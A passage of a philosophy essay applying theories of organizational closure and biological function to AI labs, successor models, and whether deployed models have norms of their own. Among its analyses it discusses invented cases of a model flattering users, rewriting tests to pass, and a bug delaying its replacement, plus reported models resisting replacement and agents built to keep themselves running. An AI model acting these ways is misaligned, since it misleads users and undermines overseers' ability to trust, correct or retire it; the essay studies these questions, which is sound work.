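Montévil and Mossio treat closure as a yes-or-no property, but they also propose a preliminary measure, the tendency to closure, which comes in degrees. They conjecture that this tendency is higher for a single-celled organism with a nucleus, such as an amoeba, than for one cell of an animal. They also think it is lower for a film of bacteria than for an individual bacterium. Organisms that depend on others show why both the yes-or-no property and the measure are useful.

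People can't make biotin, a B vitamin, and get it from plants and microbes. The body attaches it to certain enzymes, where it takes part in repeated reactions and is unchanged after each one. Biotin is therefore a constraint, not a fuel, so even a human body relies on other organisms to make one of its constraints. It still seems right to call the body closed, because it builds the enzymes, the gut that absorbs the vitamin and nearly everything else that puts it to use.

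*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, lacks much more. It has lost genes that its relatives use to make the fats in their membranes. But it has kept its own ribosomes, and it supplies the aphid with amino acids that are scarce in plant sap. On Montévil and Mossio's approach, the bacterium and the aphid together are the closed system, and each also forms a dense cluster of dependencies within it.

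A virus has genes but no ribosomes, so the cell it infects has to make its proteins. Mimivirus, a giant virus of amoebas, has genes for several enzymes that cells use to make proteins, but it still needs the amoeba's ribosomes. A virus also does little or nothing to maintain the cell, and many viruses destroy it.

A machine that needs a technician for one repair differs from a person who needs one vitamin, because the vitamin is an ingredient that the body fits into place itself, while the technician does the fitting for the machine. Schwitzgebel's robot, which orders parts and installs them itself, is closer to the person who needs a vitamin. A machine that can do nothing toward its own repair is closer to the virus, except that the technician wants the machine to work.

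The machine and the technician would resemble *Buchnera* and the aphid only if the machine helped keep the technician alive. A data center does so only through a company that sells its services and pays wages. Strict closure excludes dependence this indirect.

### Counting what a machine makes for itself

Engineers have tried to put a number on partial closure. In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build more factories from lunar soil. Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited the study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which divides closure into three kinds:

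- Matter closure: the factory can make and handle every material and part it needs.
- Energy closure: it can supply itself with enough power in the right form.
- Information closure: it can control all of the work without instructions from outside.

A factory also has to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. Sunlight and soil from the surroundings do not count against it, just as material openness allows. Supplies from Earth do, and the report measures them by mass:

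outside share = mass of outside supplies / total mass of inputs

A factory that needed nothing from Earth would score zero. According to earlier studies of manufacturing in space cited in the report, a factory could supply 90–96% of its needs, though those factories did not have to copy themselves. The rest would be "vitamin parts," such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

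Needing even a small share of inputs from outside can limit growth. Suppose a space colony needs 4 tons of parts from Earth for each new 100-ton factory, and rockets can deliver 40 tons a year. Eight factories could become 16 in a year, because eight copies need only 32 tons. The 16 could not become 32 the next year, because 16 copies need 64 tons. From then on the colony could add only ten factories a year, however many it had. This limit matters more for self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense, which has to grow, than for closure, which requires only replacement.

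RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and his colleagues developed at the University of Bath, is a working example of partial closure. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a machine that could print about half of its own parts, not counting fasteners. Its owner had to buy the motors, electronics and steel rods, which users came to call vitamins, and assemble the machine. The printed share would have been lower by mass, because the printed parts were light plastic.

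Bowyer's team compared people and printers to insects and flowers. An insect carries pollen because the flower offers nectar, and a person builds a second printer because printers make useful things. A paying customer helps an AI model in much the same way. The comparison explains why people would keep helping for years, but it doesn't make them part of the printer.

How closed a machine seems depends heavily on the unit of measurement. For example, robots that build more robots might make the frames and motors but buy the electronics.

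| To build one robot | Frame | Motors | Electronics | Share made by the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80 kg | 16 kg | 4 kg | 96% |
| Number of parts | 300 | 100 | 600 | 40% |
| Hours of work | 30 | 20 | 150 | 25% |

The robots make 96% of each new robot by mass but do only a quarter of the work. Even a share based on the number of parts can be inflated by changing what counts as a part. If the 600 electronic components arrive on ten finished circuit boards and each board counts as one part, the share the robots make rises from 40% to about 98%, even though they do the same work as before.

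The same goes for figures about AI labs, such as shares of code or hours of agent running time. None of these measures is wrong, but calling a system "90% self-producing" is meaningless without specifying which measure the percentage refers to.

### How long a system lasts without people

A different approach is to ask how long a system would keep going if everyone left. It would last until the first essential constraint failed that only people could renew. For each such constraint, the time is:

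remaining life of the part in use + number of spares × life of each spare

Spares count only if a machine can install them. The system's survival time is the shortest of these times, not their average.

Suppose a data center has its own solar panels and batteries, and four jobs keep it running. An automatic valve switches to a fresh coolant filter whenever one clogs. There are three filters and each lasts ten days, so cooling fails after 30 days unless someone restocks them. The figures are invented.

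| Job | Share of the labor | Time until the site stops if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing power equipment | 40% | 28 days |
| Replacing network parts | 35% | 60 days |
| Replacing failed disks | 20% | 180 days |
| Restocking coolant filters | 5% | 30 days |

At first, people do all four jobs, and the site would last 28 days without them. The owner then automates the top three jobs, which make up 95% of the labor, but the site would still last only 30 days without people. If the owner had automated power repairs and filters instead, machines would be doing 45% of the labor, but the site would last 60 days.

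Automating the last 5% greatly extends how long the site could run. With machines doing all four jobs, the chips would fail next. If they last six years (the middle of AI Impacts' range), their ages are evenly spread, and the models need at least a tenth of them, the site could run for about 5.4 years. It would then stop for lack of chips, because making new ones still takes people.

A reader of AI Impacts objects that such arguments overlook obvious ways for an AI to reduce its problems. This is a good objection to any exact date. For example, the models could switch off nine-tenths of the chips. If the filters then clogged a tenth as fast, they would last 300 days instead of 30. Working parts from idle machines could also serve as spares.

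But these measures make a stock of parts last longer without replacing it. Ten more spare filters would raise the 95% automated site's survival time from 30 days to 130 without changing what the site can make. Survival time is therefore a poor measure of closure, though it is a good measure of how urgently a system needs people. A stone bridge can stand for centuries without anyone, yet it produces nothing. A person without vitamin C falls ill within months, even though the body makes nearly all of its own working parts.

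Government action or a lack of money might disrupt a lab before its hardware fails. Anthropic lost the public use of two models within hours of the government's letter, and the imaginary lab with $12 billion would have run out of money in six months without customers. Automating every data center repair would not change either of these times.

The survival test is also hard to run. AI Impacts points out that an AI could be confident of replacing the whole supply chain only after trying it. People would probably notice the attempt. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects an ambiguous period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. A company could reduce the uncertainty by keeping its staff out of one data center for a month and recording every fault that would have needed them. This would reveal more about dependence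 on people than another estimate of machines' share of the labor, although a month is too short to test anything that wears out over years.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

One argument for the all-or-nothing view is that a loop with a gap is not closed. As the 95% automated site shows, a high score can mean little when the missing work is essential. The view also fits the organizational account of function, which depends on whether a system maintains its parts.

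It is hard to say what "all" includes. Under the literal definition, all three candidate systems arguably qualify today, but so do the lathe and the milling machine, so we learn very little from finding that a system qualifies.

A much stricter rule would require a system to renew every constraint that it needs and that wears out. All three systems fall far short of this. The software lineage does not make chips, the machine system cannot do its own repairs, and the lab system relies on other companies' factories. But the human body also fails this rule, because it needs biotin and cannot make it.

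The most reasonable compromise lets a system take in ready-made ingredients as long as it puts them to use itself. The body meets this rule and all three systems still fail it, but the line between an ingredient and a finished part is not sharp, and a processor that a robot installs in itself could be either. The choice of rule probably wouldn't change Mossio and Bich's view of today's machines, since they regard an artifact's purpose as extrinsic.

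With a graded view of closure, we can describe changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss. For example, the software lineage has clearly become more closed as models have taken over the coding, while the machine system has changed much less, though nobody has measured it. The weakness of the graded view is that people may add up things that don't substitute for each other. A system that has 95% of what it needs may be very close to closure, or decades away if the remaining 5% is a chip industry.

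The strict standard, which allows outside ingredients, should decide whether a system counts as self-producing. Degrees of closure are useful for tracking change, if they come with a list of the outside makers that remain.

If closure comes in degrees, a lab as a whole becomes no more closed when a model takes over a job from an employee the lab trained, because the employee was already a working part of it. The lab may even become less closed, because it could train another employee itself but has to buy the chips that run the model from someone else.

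## Whether making a successor is a way of maintaining oneself

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 in two months and recommended switching to Claude Opus 5.5. If Opus 4.5 wrote some of the code that trained Opus 5.5, it helped make its replacement. A heart's pumping helps maintain the heart, but writing that code would not have helped maintain Opus 4.5, whose weights had stopped changing before customers used it.

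Sometimes a model does benefit from its own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that staff used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. If those versions were snapshots from the same training run, the debugging was more like an embryo's growth than like having a child, because the run turned the early versions into the finished one. But a finished model that works on the next one is much like a sperm cell, in that it doesn't benefit from what it helps to make.

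### Semen and the goose's call

Biologists say that the function of semen is to fertilize eggs. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, explain why this is awkward for their own account, on which a part has a function only if it helps maintain whatever maintains it. The father maintains the semen, but the semen does not help maintain him. It benefits the child, who did not produce it. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, give another example. Greylag geese use calls to stop their young from trying to fly too soon, which protects the goslings but arguably does not benefit the parent.

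Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin had already proposed accounts that cover such cases. For Schlosser, a trait has a function if what it does is necessary, in certain circumstances, for a trait of the same type to exist later. Semen has a function on this account because it leads to sons who make semen. McLaughlin also requires that the effect benefit some system and that this benefit help to bring the trait back. Both accounts allow the trait to come back in either the same body or a new one.

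DeLancey (2006), in *Ontology and teleofunctions*, thinks it is important to distinguish self-sustaining functions from self-reproducing ones, because keeping one heart going involves a single organism, while producing another heart in a child involves two. A structure has a self-sustaining function if its effect helps keep that same structure in existence, and a self-reproducing function if its effect helps create a different structure of the same type. Hearts have self-sustaining functions, and semen has a self-reproducing one. DeLancey also rejects the idea that semen maintains the species, because a species has no clear boundary or stable form and is hard to see as a system that maintains itself.

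Saborido and colleagues keep a single concept and enlarge the system instead. An organism replaces its materials and changes shape as it grows. If yesterday's body and today's were different systems, no body would maintain itself and no heart would have a function. They count the two as one system because yesterday's body passed on its organization through an unbroken material connection. A child also grows from material that was once part of its parents. They conclude that parent and child belong to one self-maintaining organization, which outlasts either of them and which semen helps to maintain.

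Artiga and Martínez reply that this larger organization is just a lineage, so semen gets its function from what earlier semen did. Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, deny this. They point out that even the heart and lungs form a chain over time, in which the heart supports the lungs, which support the heart a moment later, and so on. Theorists describe this chain as a circle by treating the earlier and later hearts as the same. Mossio and Saborido allow this if the dependence continues without a break and a similar pattern repeats, and they apply the same rule to parents and offspring.

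The reply is consistent, but someone still has to decide which patterns are similar enough. It also commits Mossio and Saborido to treating the semen of many generations of donkeys as the same functional trait, which Artiga and Martínez call outlandish.

### Three models in a row

Suppose model A writes training code for model B, and B then writes training code for model C. The accounts differ on whether A's coding counts as maintaining itself.

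| Account | Whether A's coding has a function | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Schlosser | Yes, if B could not have become a coder without it | Engineers might have written the code instead |
| McLaughlin | Yes, if it benefits a system that reproduces itself | A gains nothing, so the system must be something else, perhaps the lab |
| DeLancey | Possibly a self-reproducing function, but not a self-sustaining one | A model would have to be a complex system of the right kind, as an organism is |
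| Saborido and colleagues | Yes, if A, B and C belong to one self-maintaining organization | The organization must pass from A to B through a material connection |
| Mossio and Saborido | Yes, if the chain from A to C folds into a closed loop | Programs that nobody thinks of as self-producing can pass too |

The chain becomes the code-and-weights loop once the weights of all three models count as one item and all the code as another. But programmers also use one version of the GCC compiler to build the next, and that chain becomes a loop in the same way.

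The material connection is harder to find. Saborido and colleagues quote the philosopher James Griesemer, who writes that reproduction is "no mere transmission or copying of form" but a flow of matter. No matter has to pass from A to B, because even if a lab starts B's training from A's weights, a computer only copies the numbers. But a lab also copies one model onto thousands of servers, and nobody thinks this makes thousands of different models. The requirement seems to suit bodies better than software, so failing it is only weak evidence against a line of models.

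A stronger objection is that A has no self-maintenance to pass on. A father's body maintains itself for years, whether or not he has children, and his child inherits the ability to do the same. A is maintained by people and machines outside it. Saborido and colleagues offer a possible answer, since they think reproduction was the most common form of self-maintenance in the chemistry that came before life. A network of reactions that made its parts faster than they broke down would grow and divide. A line of models might likewise maintain itself only by producing new models. But those reactions made the parts that carried them out, while A's code does not make the chips that run it.

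There is also less reason to stretch the account for models than for semen. In *Two dimensions of the biological function debate*, Chen (2024) observes that Saborido and colleagues worked hard to justify one kind of statement biologists make, and asks what would happen if they denied that sperm has a function. Denying it would mean disagreeing with biologists. Scientists have no comparable tradition of saying that a model's function is to make its successor, so the case for that function has to rest on how labs work.

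### What would have to stay the same

A, B and C can only be stages of one system if something connects them. In *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, Montévil and Mossio (2020) address the related question of when biologists may treat different organisms as the same for an experiment. Descent alone allows too much change. Snakes, for example, have no limbs but count as tetrapods, or four-limbed animals, because of their ancestors. A list of shared features leaves out most of the organism. They therefore require both a recent common ancestor and a shared pattern of closure, and add that this sameness fades over generations as organisms vary.

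If this test carries over to models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might belong to one system even if Claude 1 and Opus 5.5 do not. A shared brand name would show only descent, as the label on a strain of laboratory mice does. Four other things could connect the models:

- **Architecture**, the design of the network, need not stay the same. An organism can change its form greatly as it develops and still be the same organism.
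- **Data** can stay the same without connecting anything, because rival labs train on many of the same web pages. *Conserving Functions across Generations* limits heredity to constraints that are part of the closed system and assigns everything else that stays stable to the environment. On that basis, training examples that A wrote could be part of B's inheritance, but an old encyclopedia would not be.
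- **Character** changes with every release. Anthropic describes each Claude model as having a unique character, which some users prefer even when a newer model is more capable. In an interview before its retirement, Claude Opus 3 expressed a hope that its "spark" would endure in later models, though Anthropic warns that the setting can bias such answers. Character matters to closure only if it affects how the next model turns out, for instance when an old model judges a new one's conduct or passes on traits through training data.
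- **Role in the lab** matters most. If B writes code and grades data as A did, the pattern repeats.

A model's role is hard to describe without mentioning the lab. The lab's staff decide which models write training code, and they can give the job to a model unrelated to the previous one.

DiFrisco and Mossio explain in *Diachronic Identity in Complex Life Cycles* why an unbroken connection is not enough to make two stages the same individual. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are continuous, but so are a mother and her child. The difference is that reproduction changes the number of organized systems, by turning one into two or combining two into one, while development does not.

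By this rule, most new models resemble offspring. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active Claude models, so a new release usually joins its predecessors before any of them retires. If a lab instead kept training a single set of weights and deleted each old version, that would be more like development. Saborido and colleagues could still include parent and offspring in one larger organization, but that organization would not be one individual.

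### Four hard cases

**A successor with a new architecture.** A lab might replace the Transformer design with a very different one and have A write and test the code for it. The successor still depends on A, and the pattern repeats if the successor can write training code for the next model. A successor that could only generate pictures would break the pattern even if it had A's architecture. This is the easiest of the four cases for anyone who thinks the line of models is what persists.

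**A successor trained on a rival's outputs.** In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects quotes Anthropic's totals of over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and asks how much the labs gained.

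If MiniMax's model learned from Claude's answers, it is partly Claude's offspring, and Claude would be helping to maintain a line of models that spans two companies, one of which is trying to prevent this. A defender of the lineage could object that MiniMax's model does nothing for Claude. But B does nothing for A either, and MiniMax's model could help train another model just as B does. To exclude MiniMax's model, the defender has to point to things that Claude models share and it lacks, such as Anthropic's staff, private code and computers, which belong to the lab.

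Suppose a lab retires model C, trains no successor and closes. A mule's heart has a function because it keeps the mule alive, even though mules usually have no offspring. But C's coding did not keep C running, so if the system is the line of models, whether that coding had a function seems to depend on whether anyone later trained a successor. Mossio and Saborido can partly avoid this result, because they allow explanations that refer to what a part will do or would do. The answer is simpler if the system is the lab, because C's work contributed to the lab for as long as the lab operated. The line might also resume after a gap if someone had kept the weights.

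A model that only repaired its own servers would, like the mule, help to maintain itself without reproducing. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* describes a partial example. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use to cope with surges in traffic. This moved capacity around without repairing anything, but one can imagine a model that directs robots to replace its servers' faulty drives and cables. That model would benefit from its own repairs, so the system would not need to include any other model.

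A model that repairs the servers it runs on comes closer to maintaining itself than a more capable model that designs its successor. But it maintains itself only in a limited sense, because it did not make its own weights or the spare parts. The lab could also load another model onto the same servers, and the earlier repairs would then keep that model running instead.

### Models as replaceable parts

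The lining of the human gut constantly sheds old cells, and other cells divide to replace them. This division is reproduction for the cells and maintenance for the body. It can be both on DiFrisco and Mossio's way of counting, because each division adds a cell without adding a body. Similarly, a new release adds a model without adding a lab. If a lab ever reproduces, it does so when some of its people leave to start another, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

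If the lab is the system that persists, A's coding no longer has to benefit A. A new model helps the lab keep its customers, and the lab keeps A running while A is useful. Bodies also have parts whose work ends in their replacement. Skin cells, for example, move outward, die and form a protective layer, and the body then sheds them.

Anthropic's retirement notices are consistent with this view. The company retires functioning models when it needs their capacity for new ones, and it chooses replacements to suit customers' work. It now recommends Haiku 4.5 to former users of Claude 1.3 and Opus 4.8 to former users of Claude 2.1, though several other models came out in between. OpenAI's researchers likewise switched to other models when the company restricted Astra.

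The comparison with cells is imperfect because a dividing cell supplies the material and machinery for the new cells, while a lab can train a model from random weights with no help from an older one. A line of models could outlive its lab, as cells can outlive a body. If a bankrupt lab sold its weights and code, the buyer could train the next model. Researchers still grow cells descended from a tumor sample that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951, the year she died, and this does not mean that her body was never a system with cells as its parts.

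The facts therefore suggest that the lab, rather than the line of models, is what persists. They do not show that the lab produces itself, since it still relies on other companies for its chips. A model that helps train its successor is roughly like an employee who helps keep the company going by training a replacement, but still leaves.

The line of models would have a stronger claim to maintaining itself if it could continue for several generations without human help, and could move from one company's computers to another's without losing that ability. The lab would then be more like a replaceable host. At present, people at the lab decide whether to make another model, which older models will help make it, and when to retire those models.

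## Whether deployed models would have norms of their own

If a lab became self-producing, a model it had trained and deployed would be one of its parts, as a heart is part of a body. The model might then have a norm that did not come from its designers or users.

### What gives a part a function

On the 2009 account by Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function if it contributes to a system's upkeep, the system produces and maintains it, and the system has differentiated parts. Oxygen helps to maintain the body, but the body does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. Oxygen's role in the body does not explain why oxygen exists. A heart too damaged to pump is dysfunctional, because the body still maintains it but it no longer contributes to the body's upkeep. The heart's thumping is usually a side effect, but it could become a secondary function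 in a society where doctors listen to hearts, because the diagnosis helps to keep the heart going.

The same AI model could therefore be functional in one company and only useful in another. If a small lab paid Anthropic to use Claude, Claude's coding might help maintain the lab, but the lab would not have produced Claude.

An activity can have a function without being vital. Even if a lab could go back to writing all its code by hand, its models' coding could still have a function while the lab relied on it.

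### From closure to a norm

Applied to a lab, the argument runs as follows:

1. The lab system, including its staff, is closed and maintains itself.
2. It has differentiated parts.
3. A deployed model helps to maintain it.
4. The lab produces and maintains the model.
5. A part that meets these conditions works badly if it fails to make its contribution, whatever anyone wants from it.
6. A deployed model therefore has a norm that does not depend on anyone's wishes.

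The premise about closure is the most doubtful. Today's labs fail the strict standard for self-production because they rely on other companies' chip factories. If the closed system is the whole economy, a model's function is whatever it does for the economy, and one lab's revenue matters only as far as the economy needs that lab. The rest of the argument is therefore about a lab that meets the strict standard.

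The premise about differentiation clearly holds, since weights, graders, chips and engineers do different jobs. The premise about contribution holds for a model that earns money or writes the lab's code, but not for every model a lab keeps. For example, Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models, and a stored file that nobody runs contributes nothing. Mossio and colleagues say that a trait that no longer does its old job *had* a function, and the same can be said of a retired model in storage.

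The lab produces its models, and the models do not produce themselves. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) thinks they come close to the autopoietic definition of life, because language models already write code and data that go into other language models, but he thinks they lack a boundary that they make themselves. A model is a file on a machine that someone else runs. It can still have a function, since a heart has one and does not produce itself either.

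A more serious objection is that a lab keeps a model in service because managers notice that it covers its costs, while a body supplies its heart with blood without noticing what the heart does. If the staff keep the model because they want what it does, its purpose may just be the one they give it, as with a hammer. The best reply is that what the staff want can differ from what keeps the lab going. They might want an honest model while the lab stays in business because the model flatters its users. In that case, the lab's needs set a standard for the model that the staff did not choose and may dislike.

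For Mossio and colleagues, a system's norms are the conditions under which it can exist. These conditions describe what has to happen for the system to last, but they don't give anyone a reason to want it to last. Even the blood vessels that feed a tumor can work well or badly in this sense. At most, then, the argument shows that a model can work well or badly as part of a lab.

Nor does it establish that the norm is good for the model. A heart's norm applies to the heart but serves the body.

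### Four standards for the same behavior

People can judge what a model does by at least four standards, which are easy to confuse because they often agree:

- The design standard is what the model's designers intend. Artiga and Martínez give the example of a prototype corkscrew, which is for uncorking bottles even if it never opens one, because its designer meant it to.
- The training standard is the effect that training rewarded, whether or not the designers foresaw it.
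- The upkeep standard is the model's contribution to a lab that maintains itself and the model.
- The survival standard is whatever would keep this particular model running.

Four invented cases help distinguish them. In each, the lab is closed and its designers want honest, careful work. In the first, a model praises a weak business plan, and the pleased customer renews a subscription. In the second, a model refuses to help a customer break into a rival's computers, and the customer leaves. In the third, a model writing training code makes a mistake that silently skips a tenth of the data. In the fourth, a model that has to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests instead.

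| Case | Design standard | Training standard | Upkeep standard | Survival standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that raises revenue | Failure | Success, if raters preferred praise | Success, until customers lose trust | Success, if popular models stay in service |
| Refusal that loses a customer | Success | Success, if training rewarded such refusals | Failure, unless helping would have cost the lab more | Failure, if lost sales bring retirement closer |
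| Bug in training code | Failure | Failure, if training rewarded correct code | Failure, because the successor is worse | Possibly success, if a poor successor delays the model's replacement |
| Cheating on a graded task | Failure | Success, if cheating earned rewards | Failure, if the lab relies on the false result | Success, if the score keeps the model in use |

No two standards give the same result in all four cases. Only the upkeep standard corresponds to the heart's norm, because it depends on what the lab needs and not on what anyone intended or rewarded. It can also conflict with honesty, since a flattering model may be working perfectly by this standard.

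Whether flattery counts as a success depends on when it is judged. If flattery keeps 10,000 customers who would otherwise have left, and each pays $20 a month, the lab gains $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million in the first year. If 30,000 other customers then find that the praise misled them and leave, the lab loses $600,000 a month. It is now $400,000 a month worse off than it would have been without the flattery, so the first year's gain is gone after six more months, and the lab has a net loss by the end of the second year.

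Saborido and colleagues say that attributing a function requires observing a system for long enough to see closure. For a lab, that presumably means long enough for it to replace its models and much of its equipment, so the later verdict should count for more. But dishonesty might never cost more than it earns.

It is also unclear whether the refusal harms the lab overall. Refusing harmful requests may help a lab avoid restrictions like those the US government placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and one lost customer would then matter little in comparison. Similarly, a fever uses up energy but can help the body fight an infection.

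The upkeep standard does not by itself give a model interests, and the bug is the clearest example. A faulty successor is bad for the lab, but it might keep the older model in service for another few months. If the older model had an interest in its own survival, the bug would be good for it, yet the model has malfunctioned by the upkeep standard. Butlin (2022) observes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a heart's activity can be more or less successful without making the heart an agent. Likewise, a model with only an upkeep norm could succeed or fail without being an agent.

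The survival standard does not give a model interests either, because it applies to anything that can cease to exist. A knife lasts longer in a drawer, but that does not give it an interest in staying there. Mossio and Bich hold that only an organism has its own continued existence as its goal. For a model to have interests, something would have to connect its activity to its own continued existence.

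### Responding to threats to one's own existence

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed such a connection in 2005. He argued that a system that only produces itself could survive in a stable environment but could not cope when conditions changed. Living things also have what he called adaptivity, which involves three things:

- There are limits beyond which the system cannot go on existing.
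- The system can distinguish changes that bring it closer to those limits from changes that take it further away.
- It acts on the dangerous changes so as to slow or reverse them before it reaches the limits.

Thirst is an example. A person dies if their blood becomes too salty, but long before that, cells in the brain respond to the rising salt concentration, the kidneys save water and the person looks for a drink. Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that can act somewhat independently of the processes it regulates but is still part of the same self-maintaining system.

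A thermostat also detects a change and corrects it, but a cold room does not threaten the thermostat. *A Matter of Time* similarly notes that a thermostat and a cell can both behave stably although the norms that govern them have different origins. It sets a higher bar for agency by requiring a system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. Theorists in this tradition disagree about whether a system without adaptivity could be a minimal agent.

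An ordinary deployed model does not meet Di Paolo's requirement. Giving a bad answer does not change its weights, and unless someone connects it to the relevant records, it cannot detect that a power supply is failing or that its retirement date is near. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) classifies persistent personal assistants and other disembodied language agents as lacking precariousness, the condition in which a system's continuation is uncertain and matters to the system. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts organisms, whose dealings with the world succeed or fail relative to their own viability, with language models, which depend on outside signals to evaluate what they produce.

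The Claude models that acted against their developers' intentions when they faced replacement are a harder case, because their behavior did respond to a threat to their continued use. But adaptivity requires a standing ability to monitor the conditions the system actually depends on. The behavior shows only that a model can act on a threat it reads about in a test, where people had set up both the threat and the means of responding.

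*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) may describe the nearest thing to such an ability. The researchers gave six language-model agents long-term memory, internet access and a fixed monthly budget. Each call to the language model used some of the budget, and the researchers treated running out as death. The agents ran for about twelve weeks with no assigned task except, in effect, to keep going.

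Early on, a timer woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description to greet the next "self" that woke. Later, the researchers let the agent set the interval. As money ran short and websites blocked their attempts to earn more, the agents changed strategy, for example by posting less and looking for better places to publish. This led to the project's first outside income.

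Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life. They call ordinary coding agents "sophisticated automation, not autonomy," because such agents pursue tasks that people set and evaluate. Their own agents arguably meet a weak version of Di Paolo's requirement, because they have a limit, some information about how close they are to it, and ways to move away from it.

But the researchers set the limit themselves, and an agent's files would survive its "death." People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. The team removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, so some of the agents' persistence was part of the design. A useful follow-up would give some agents false readings of their budgets. If these agents saved money only when the reading was low, whatever the true balance, that alone would not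 rule out norms of their own, since people can also feel thirsty when they do not need water. But it would show how easily someone else could take control of their self-regulation.

Even if the agents clearly succeeded, they would be adaptive without being self-producing, because they can manage a budget but do not make their weights or the computers that run them. In a closed lab, by contrast, a model could be a product of the self-maintaining system but do no regulating on its own behalf. The lab would do the regulating. If its cash fell from 24 months of spending to six, managers would cut costs or raise prices, perhaps with a model's advice. The lab would then be a better candidate than the model for an agent with norms of its own.

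An earlier test of agency, from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), gives memory a larger role. It requires an agent's actions to reflect its abilities, its environment, and what it has learned and done as an individual. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, and suggested combining them with a memory-based design and modules for carrying out experiments. OpenLife's agents have the kind of personal history that those models lacked. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately avoided requiring an agent to be alive, so passing their test would not show that a model regulates itself for its own sake.

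### Understanding norms

A model can be good at reasoning about norms whether or not it has any of its own. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that frontier language models already have considerable normative competence. They can apply general commitments to particular situations and follow long documents about how to behave that do much more than list permitted and forbidden acts.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) holds, on the contrary, that systems trained by optimization can follow rules but cannot be governed by norms. One of its examples is a chatbot that assured lawyers that the court cases it had cited were real. The failure is striking, but it is weak evidence that no system of this kind could do better, since people also vouch for things they should have checked. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) takes a middle position about conversation. It denies that language models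 are true linguistic agents but accepts that people still make sense of things with them, although the people have to do more of the work.

This dispute matters for how far people should trust models, but understanding norms is different from having norms of one's own. A heart has a norm without understanding anything, and a model might understand every written norm and still lack the kind a heart has. A model with both could recognize that flattery was helping to maintain the lab and refuse to flatter anyone, as a person can decide to fast despite needing food.

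### Functions that come from training

On the etiological account, a system can have norms because of its history, without closure. Butlin argues that learning can give a system norms in the same way as natural selection. Training tends to keep combinations of weights that have the right effects and change those that have the wrong ones, so the effects help explain why the trained model has its features.

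One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, an early image classifier. Training adjusted its weights until certain internal patterns led it to label pictures of pandas correctly. On Butlin's account, the function of those patterns is to produce the label "panda", and they malfunction if they produce it for a picture of a skunk. This account does not require AlexNet to help maintain the computer it runs on.

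Butlin distinguishes functions, which belong to features of a system, from goals, which belong to the whole system. A system has a goal only if it learned to choose outputs for the sake of what they make possible later. The image classifier AlexNet did not learn to do this, because its answer about one picture had no effect on which picture came next. A program that learns to play video games by reinforcement learning meets the condition, because it can learn to make a move that earns no points but leads to a position where it can earn many.

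One method, Q-learning, works by estimating the total future reward from each move. After a move, the program corrects its estimate in the direction of this error:

error = *R* + *γQ*(next) − *Q*(now)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(now) is the current estimate for the move just made, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best move available afterward, and *γ* is the factor that discounts later rewards. For example, picking up a key might earn nothing, but the program has already learned that opening a door with it is worth 10 points. If *γ* is 0.9 and its estimate for picking up the key is still zero, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program raises that estimate and becomes more likely to pick up the key in order to open the door.

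Deployed models have fixed weights, but Butlin thinks an agent that stops learning remains an agent, because how it learned still explains how it acts. In 2022 he judged that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their outputs did not affect their later inputs during training. His reasoning implies that a model trained by reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, where each command changes what the model reads next, would be an agent with goals in his sense.

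Having these goals is not enough to have interests. Butlin wants to mark the most basic difference between agents and other things, and on his account a program that plays Atari games is an agent. But few people would conclude that losing a game is bad for the program.

His view also has an awkward consequence for distillation. He holds that if a system is trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does, the copy is not an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the later benefits of its outputs. If MiniMax trained a model only to imitate Claude's answers, the two could behave alike on every task even though only Claude had goals. Anyone who ties norms to history has to accept results like this. They are easier to accept for functions, where a real coin already differs from a perfect forgery only in its history, than for agency.

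Some etiological theorists may require natural selection in the strict sense, with reproduction and inherited differences. Hintze shows that small language models can have both. His simplest model writes out a program, and the program trains a new model to write out the same program. He sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and each time 14 or 15 were exact copies and the rest had fatal errors. One error changed the filename under which the program saved the new model, so the surrounding software could not find the model. In a second version, the program also contained comments, which the computer ignores. A typo in one comment was harmless, and all 20 offspring in the next generation inherited it.

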